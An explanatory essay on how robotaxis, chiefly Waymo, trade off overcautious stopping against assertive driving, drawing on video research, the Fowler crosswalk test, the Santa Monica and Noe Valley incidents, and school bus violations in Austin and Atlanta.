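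Human drivers can clear up this kind of confusion with a gesture, a glance or the horn, though they rarely need to in ordinary traffic. The Conversation's *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting*, an essay based on the video research, describes halting as the cars' most common response to anything unusual. They could stop for a slightly misplaced traffic cone or another driver who was slow to enter a four-way stop. The essay suggests that designers should treat gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping as ways to make and accept offers. A car letting someone else go first might stop well back and stay still, while one that is about to go keeps creeping forward.

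Brown has since filmed self-driving cars in the United States. At four-way stops, according to Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), the cars took a long time to decide whether to go, sometimes moved off at the same moment as another driver, and then stopped again. Slow decisions prolong this kind of deadlock. If each of two stopped cars has a 50% chance of starting in each round, and both stop again when they start together, exactly one starts in half the rounds, so the deadlock lasts two rounds on average. That is two seconds if a round takes one second, but six if the AV needs three seconds to decide. People usually do better because they notice the other car creeping and adjust before either has committed.

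The same confusion occurs with slower machines. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed cleaning robots at a European airport for six hours. They discuss how a robot that stops suddenly can make the people around it stop too, so that nobody knows who should move.

Robotaxis sometimes stop deliberately as a fallback. InsideEVs, a car news site, explains that a Waymo that can't recover from a situation enters a "minimal risk condition", coming to a controlled stop while remote staff look at its sensor feeds. The staff can suggest a route but can't steer the car, and if that fails, Waymo may send someone to fetch it. Stopping minimizes risk only where a stopped car is harmless. *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (Guzman, 2023) reports that in January 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise stood in a San Francisco intersection while drivers honked and steered around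 it.

In March 2026, a stopped Waymo got in the way of an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin. The emergency service told Axios that the car had briefly interfered with one ambulance's access (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). A police officer soon moved the car, and the service said there was no significant effect on patient care. A bystander filmed the obstruction, but the video doesn't show how much it affected the emergency response.

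Posted videos are also a heavily selected sample, because passengers are more likely to share a trip when something odd happens. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of trips include an awkward halt, and that passengers post 20% of those trips but only 0.1% of the rest. Two thirds of the posted videos would then show a halt. The Halting Problem is good evidence that people misread stopped cars and of how this happens, but it can't establish how often it happens. Its footage also shows older software, though Brown's later filming suggests that the problem has persisted through several updates.

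### From deference to assertiveness

In 2015, engineers on Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, were already trying to make its cars drive less cautiously. Fortune (2015) reported that they were designing the cars to creep at stop signs, cut corners and pause less often. Until then, the cars had braked for even minor threats and never crossed a double yellow line. Human drivers had rear-ended them in 12 of their 16 minor accidents, possibly because the cars were too cautious.

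San Francisco's drivers came to know Waymo's cars for their politeness. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, recalls that a Waymo would wait if it reached a stop sign at the same time as another driver. This politeness put off one regular passenger, who stopped taking Waymos downtown because they weren't agile enough. The passenger had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture.

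In May 2025 a San Francisco Chronicle reporter took three trips in Waymo cars with William Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who had been documenting changes in how they drove. According to the local news site SFist, the cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the roadway, as many human drivers do, although this is technically against the rules. Waymo confirmed that it was testing more humanlike behaviour. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, later told Bindley that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive".

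The reports of what the cars now do vary in quality:

| Behaviour | Who reported it | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| Goes around a stopped delivery truck, across a double yellow line | Waymo | Intended |
| Accelerates as soon as a pedestrian has passed its front | The pedestrian | Confirms only the general change |
| Two cars change lanes at once in a tunnel | A driver behind them | None reported |
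| Makes an illegal U-turn | Two police officers who saw it | An operator apologised and said the company would look into it |
| Rolls through a stop | A resident, who heard it from a friend | Says its cars are designed to stop fully |

Waymo says it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road, but that rules can conflict. For example, a driver behind a parked truck may have to either cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic. This reasoning doesn't apply to an illegal U-turn, which could equally be a mistake or a result of the new policy.

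The effect of moving off early at a crosswalk is easier to estimate. Suppose a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s has passed the car and has 7 metres left to the far kerb. A car that waits until the road is clear loses another 5 seconds. If it starts at once from 2 metres short of the pedestrian's line and accelerates at 2 m/s², it reaches that line 1.4 seconds after the pedestrian has left its path. By then the pedestrian is about 2 metres away. Some researchers would count that post-encroachment time of 1.4 seconds as a near miss, but Liu and colleagues, who tested Autoware, would have called a wait of two seconds or more overcautious. The margin between starting too soon and waiting too long is therefore very small. The pedestrian may also find a car accelerating right behind them unpleasant, even if the danger has passed.

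### Whether predictable means safer

Waymo argues that assertive driving makes its cars easier to anticipate. David Margines, a director of product management, said the specialists who drive the cars to train them aimed to follow every traffic law and get passengers to their destinations in a reasonable time. Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco* quotes him as saying that the company expected "a trade-off" between these goals but didn't find one. He thinks an assertive driver blends in and does what other people expect. Ludwick adds that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that the change was necessary for Waymo to expand in San Francisco.

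The video research supports part of this, since a car that goes promptly on its turn avoids the stand-offs that Brown filmed. Margines also showed the Chronicle a video from Austin, according to the newspaper's account quoted on the forum page *Waymos are getting more assertive*. A sedan pulls out from behind a truck into a Waymo's path, and the Waymo brakes, swerves and taps its horn. The driving is impressive, but quick reactions would help a timid car just as much. SFist notes that it hadn't seen the data behind the safety claim. The crash record since 2025 shows no sign of added danger overall, but it includes too few injured pedestrians to establish whether they face more danger.

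People's expectations also depend on what they are used to. Marc Schreiber, the pedestrian in the table, told Bindley he was "taken off guard" when the Waymo accelerated behind him. A human driver doing the same might not have surprised him, but he had learned to expect something else from a Waymo. A software update can change how a whole fleet drives much faster than a city's pedestrians can adjust.

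Critics argue that Waymo is giving up the safety that made its cars worth having. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, calls the change "bizarre" for a company with such a good safety record. Streetsblog California's *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit* (2025) objects to news coverage that lists obeying the speed limit as a drawback. A driver who wants to go 40 mph loses about 13 seconds per mile behind a Waymo doing 35, a small delay in exchange for slower traffic near pedestrians. In this view, if a fleet is safer than human drivers, the public should get the full benefit, and the company shouldn't trade part of it for shorter trips.

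Both sides tend to group together assertive manoeuvres that have different benefits and risks. Going around a double-parked car can save everyone in the queue several minutes, without harming or delaying anyone else if the oncoming lane is clear. Moving off behind a pedestrian saves a few seconds, while the pedestrian bears the discomfort and whatever risk there is. Ludwick's argument about blocked traffic is therefore strong for the first manoeuvre but weak for the second. Waymo could keep the first and drop the second, which would give its critics much less to complain about.

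### A columnist at a crosswalk

The best-known test of how robotaxis treat pedestrians predates the reports that their behaviour changed. In December 2024, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist for the Washington Post, filmed himself at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, he took one step off the kerb and waited to see whether each Waymo would stop. In more than 20 attempts, the cars stopped about three times in ten. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, notes that Fowler recorded over a dozen failures in a single week.

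Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, such as forward motion, and that a car might not stop if the cars beside it don't. The company didn't admit to breaking any law, but acknowledged that it could improve. Fowler answered that the law requires drivers to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, whatever the software predicts.

Fowler was waiting for the car to slow before he walked on, but the car would not slow until he walked on. Most intention predictors treat a person who steps out and then stands still as someone who has decided to wait. But he may have stood still because the car kept coming, so its own speed helped produce the evidence that he wasn't crossing. He found that he could make the cars stop by darting into the street, a bad habit that planners should not teach pedestrians.

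The road's 35 mph speed limit makes the problem harder. At that speed, a car braking at 3 m/s² needs about 41 metres to stop, so the planner has to choose between braking and continuing when the pedestrian has barely left the kerb. A car doing 20 mph needs only 13 metres, which is a reason to slow down before a crosswalk where someone is standing.

Many human drivers didn't stop for Fowler either, as Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* points out from his video. The accounts don't include a count of those drivers, so we can't tell whether the Waymos did better or worse than the other traffic. The Waymo figure is also rough. Six stops in 20 attempts is compatible with a true stopping rate of about 12% to 54%, and all the attempts were by one man at one crosswalk. Other people told Fowler that the cars were too careful on quiet streets.

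Waymo's rule about adjacent cars may have a safety reason. If one car stops and the car in the next lane doesn't, the first may tempt a pedestrian into the path of the second. Phil Koopman, who studies AV safety at Carnegie Mellon University, instead thinks robotaxis should stop conspicuously for anyone standing on the road in a marked crosswalk, because this might encourage other drivers to stop too. A researcher could test this by counting how often human drivers yield when a Waymo has stopped first.

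### Two children in the road

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It was drop-off time, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. The child had minor injuries. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also said, based on its model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

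If those figures are right, the braking made a large difference. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a collision at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14. But the comparison takes the situation as given and leaves out how fast a careful driver would have approached. Braking from 17 to 6 mph takes the same distance as braking from 15.9 mph to a stop:

17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9

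With the same braking and the child at the same distance, the car would have stopped in time if it had been driving just over 1 mph slower. But Riggs told KQED that Waymos keep to the speed limit in school zones while many people don't, and that a faster car would have done more harm.

NHTSA opened an investigation six days after the crash. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, writes that the investigation covers how the cars are meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including their speed, and what the car did after the impact. The California Department of Motor Vehicles said it was working with NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't issue penalties. Nothing in these reports connects the crash to the more assertive driving. The child was hidden until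 the last moment, so the planner's best option was to slow down before the child came into view.

In the second case, the car didn't touch anyone. One Friday morning in August 2026, Ben Fisher was crossing a street in San Francisco's Noe Valley with his two-year-old daughter when she fell in the crosswalk. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, reports that Fisher saw a Waymo leave a nearby stop sign just as she stumbled. He rushed forward and put her stroller between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. He believes she could easily have died. Waymo says its sensors had detected them both and the car had already stopped before he moved the stroller in front of it.

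The two accounts disagree about the order of events, which the car's records should be able to settle, but they differ less than they seem to about the danger. If the car was moving at 3 m/s, it could have stopped within 1.5 metres by braking at 3 m/s², so the software may have had the situation under control. But at that speed, a car 4 metres away would reach a child on the ground in 1.3 seconds, and a parent would not wait to see whether it stopped. Fisher said the car displayed a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, but he didn't rely on it. Waymo said it was still working on how its cars communicate their movements. As with the rolling starts, when a car begins to move while somebody is still in the crosswalk, that person has to trust that it will stop again. There is no evidence, though, that the 2025 changes caused this start.

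### School buses

Every US state requires traffic in both directions to stop when a school bus stops on an undivided two-lane road to let children on or off, so a planner has no trade-off to make. By November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymos passing its stopped buses. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December to update their software, but the violations continued, and Austin's count had reached 23 by late January. On 19 December, a Waymo drove through the opposing lane as a child was preparing to cross to the bus. Atlanta's schools recorded another nine violations from May 2025 onwards.

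Both districts asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters every week, that none of these incidents had led to a collision, and that its cars do better around buses than human drivers do. Riggs looked into the Austin cases and said that Waymo was not entirely at fault in all of them. The National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation on the day of the Santa Monica crash.

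This evidence is better than most because bus cameras record violations whether or not anyone finds them interesting. They also catch human drivers, some of whom passed the same buses alongside the Waymos. An association of state transport officials estimates that US drivers commit about 42 million such violations a year. But Peña's comparison with human drivers can't be checked, because nobody has published how many stopped buses Waymo met in Austin, and Waymo's figure of "thousands" a week covers the whole country. The evidence that the first fix failed is clearer. Hawkins (2026) also notes in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that software updates haven't always fixed the problems they were meant to.

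Larger collections of incidents also lack a denominator. According to SFist, CNN reviewed government records, lawsuits, complaints and videos and found hundreds of cases in which Waymos allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians or got in the way of emergency crews. Waymo called them a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Both statements can be true, but the fraction isn't an error rate, because many close calls leave no complaint or video. Counts will also rise as the service grows. If a fleet doubles its mileage and cuts its incident rate by a third, it still has a third more incidents.

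### People who take advantage

A car that always gives way encourages people to go first, as Millard-Ball predicted for pedestrians. VICE's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren't, Argues Computer Scientist* describes Brown's similar argument about drivers. If an AV slows whenever a collision is possible, other drivers may learn to cut in front of it, which could raise the risk of a crash.

There are signs that some did learn. In WHRO's interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said that when a Waymo and another car tied at a four-way stop, the Waymo used to be certain to let the other driver go. People have also deliberately disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. This exploits the fallback stop and has little to do with courtesy, so a more assertive planner wouldn't prevent it.

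It can be hard to tell exploitation from ordinary use of a right of way. One commenter on Slashdot described a Waymo at a three-way stop while a crowd crossed to a parking garage. Five or six cars were stuck for at least five minutes, and the commenter blamed the pedestrians for not letting them through. Others replied that the pedestrians had priority and probably outnumbered the people in the cars. Five cars waiting five minutes each lose 25 minutes in total, while a ten-second break in the crowd might have delayed 20 pedestrians by a little over three minutes in total. Letting the cars go would have reduced the total delay, but the planner has no authority to override the pedestrians' priority. A traffic light or a person directing the crowd could fairly have made the pedestrians wait.

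Dealing with people who break the rules is harder still. In 2019, an erratic driver filmed an encounter with a driverless Waymo van. In the comments on Brad Ideas' *Waymo unmanned vehicle has debatable encounter with erratic videographer*, one reader praised the van for slowly moving in front of the other car once it had stopped, since the van had the right of way. The blogger disagreed and thought an AV should become more cautious when another driver flagrantly ignores the rules. Extra caution is safer in the moment, but it also rewards the erratic driver.

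There seems to be no published count of how often drivers cut in front of robotaxis or pedestrians block them, compared with how often the same people do this to human drivers. The anecdotes also differ. Tech Brew (2023) took five Waymo rides in June 2023 and found that pedestrians and drivers kept well clear, apparently because they weren't sure what the car would do. Waymo's cars may now honk when another driver cuts them off, but without such counts, outsiders can't tell whether the honking or the more assertive driving has discouraged this behavior.

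### Comfort and trust

Good surveys of people who live with robotaxis are scarce. Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) asked readers about their experiences. Supporters cited lower injury rates among pedestrians, while others worried about the driving, privacy and jobs. A year after the reports of more assertive driving, one reader complained that Waymos freeze or overreact to minor obstacles and cause traffic jams. People with strong opinions are the most likely to write in, so the replies don't measure how common each concern is.

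The individual accounts suggest that comfort depends on whether a person is inside the car, on foot or behind it. The passenger who used to avoid Waymos downtown now thinks they drive as well as an Uber driver, although she sometimes finds them very close to other cars. As a pedestrian, Schreiber preferred them when they followed the law strictly. A third San Franciscan doesn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo that makes a full stop on an empty street, but doesn't entirely trust one to judge when a rolling stop is safe.

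Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres injured test drivers at Waymo and at Zoox, another robotaxi company, and kept some off work for months. Test drivers spend far longer in the cars than passengers do and may be trying unfinished software, so little can be inferred from their injuries about an ordinary ride. The injuries do show that braking hard to protect people outside the car can hurt its occupants.

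A useful survey would choose residents at random and ask each one separate questions about riding in a robotaxi, driving behind one, and walking or cycling near one. Companies' passenger ratings can't replace it, because passengers have chosen the service and benefit from a faster trip. Even one person can give opposite answers about being inside and outside the car. Fowler found his Waymo rides smooth and relaxing but concluded that the safest place around an AV was inside it.
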